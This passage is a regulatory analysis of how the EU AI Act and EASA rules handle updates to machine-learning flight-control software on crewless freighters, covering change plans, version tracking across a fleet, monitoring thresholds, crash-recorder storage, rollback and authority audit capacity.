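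Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements. A provider need not repeat the assessment for changes that it determined in advance and documented at the first one. Recital 128, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, explains that this covers algorithms that adapt automatically, provided that the first assessment considered the changes. This permission is close to the FDA's change plan and could in principle cover learning in flight.

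Only the duty in Article 15(4) reaches aircraft, because Article 108 and its 2026 additions refer only to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Article 15 is in that section, while Article 43 is in Section 5. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change this. It replaced the third paragraph of Article 43 but left the fourth paragraph and Article 15(4) as they were.

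Only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply directly to any aviation products, and the only such products are unmanned aircraft. These articles would therefore apply to a crewless freighter but not to a crewed one, while Article 43(4) would apply to neither.

Aviation rules must still take account of the duty to describe predetermined changes. This duty comes from Article 11, in Section 2, which requires technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex IV, including a detailed description of any such changes. The rules do not have to take account of the exemption that makes the description worthwhile for a developer.

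The gap looks deliberate, since the EU meant to leave aviation's approval procedures alone and aviation already has its own way of classifying changes. The Act doesn't stop the Commission from writing an equivalent of Article 43(4) into aviation rules, and EASA's planned second proposal would be the natural place for it. For now EASA's policy leans against this, although AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes EASA's support for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". A change plan for the strong wing could be one such experiment.

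Several of the Act's duties after sale, set out in Articles 20 and 26 of Section 3, also do not carry over. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces their current text. Under Article 20, a provider whose system does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, whoever uses the system must monitor it, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

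For machinery, the same Omnibus requires the Commission to write into the rules both Section 2 and the Act's articles on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Leaving those articles out of the aviation rules may do little harm, because aviation has its own long-established systems for reporting and correcting defects. However, those systems developed around designs that stay the same between approvals.

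### Oversight that makes updates governable

Whichever arrangement an authority chooses, it has to know which version each aircraft is running. Suppose the maker installs a quarterly release on five freighters a night in a fleet of 300. The rollout takes 60 nights, so two versions are in service for about two-thirds of every quarter. The records should link each flight to a version, and the flight computer should check its parameters against the register before departure. If the policy carries values from one flight to the next, the register has to cover those too. EASA includes configuration control in its AI framework, but the questions it suggests to other authorities do not cover versions across a fleet.

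Before in-service monitoring begins, the maker has to choose how many justified interventions by the monitor in a month should start an investigation. The freighter's safety assessment was based on an assumed rate of one unsafe command in 10,000 hours, so we would expect about five justified interventions a month across the fleet.

| Threshold per month | Needless investigation | Average time to notice that the rate has doubled |
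|---|---|---|
| 10 interventions | Once in about 2.6 years | 1.8 months |
| 12 interventions | Once in about 15 years | 3.3 months |

The lower threshold seems better because an investigation every few years is little work, although at the false alarm rate assumed earlier, sensor noise would add about 360 interventions a month. An analyst would have to separate the genuine interventions from these before counting them, and could do so from the recorded strain readings.

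This method doesn't work for a policy that learns in flight. Each aircraft has its own version, which would have one genuine intervention every five years on average, far too few to reveal a doubling. The maker would have to track something that varies continuously, such as the aileron movement each aircraft uses in gusts of a given strength, and compare it with the same measurement for the version the authority first approved.

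Accident investigators need to be able to rebuild the policy as it was at the moment of the accident, so the recordings must survive a crash. The policy takes little space to store. At four bytes each, 20,000 parameters take 80 kilobytes, and a copy after each of two daily flights would add up to about 58 megabytes a year. If the parameters change many times during a flight, the recorder can store the starting values and every sensor reading, and investigators can run the learning again on the ground. Their computer must then round its arithmetic exactly as the aircraft's did, so the maker should demonstrate such a reconstruction before approval.

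Several parties can act to take a version out of use. The captain can switch the function off, the airline can stop using it, and the maker can recommend its removal. The FAA can make removal compulsory through an airworthiness directive. Because the maker loses money and reputation by withdrawing a version, a change plan could suspend a version automatically when it crosses a threshold. The maker would then have to persuade the authority that it is safe to resume.

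Rolling back to the previous version may also require new tests, for example if the fleet has received slower actuators since that version was in use. On the light wing, rollback may be the only alternative to grounding the fleet or restricting its speed.

None of this works unless the authority's staff can check it. EASA suggests that authorities ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they can review themselves. It also recommends a group that combines certification, data, cybersecurity, legal and human factors specialists. These are sensible starting points, but they don't show that any authority yet has enough staff who can interpret training logs.

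Spot checks would not make up for a shortage of staff. If 2 of 20 releases broke the terms of the change plan and the authority audited 5 of the 20 at random, it would miss both bad releases 55% of the time. It would be better for software to check every release against the plan's limits and tests, while the authority's specialists examine whether the plan is still adequate. The specialists should also be able to retrain a version from the maker's data and settings and test it, because otherwise the authority would have to accept the maker's account of its own updates.
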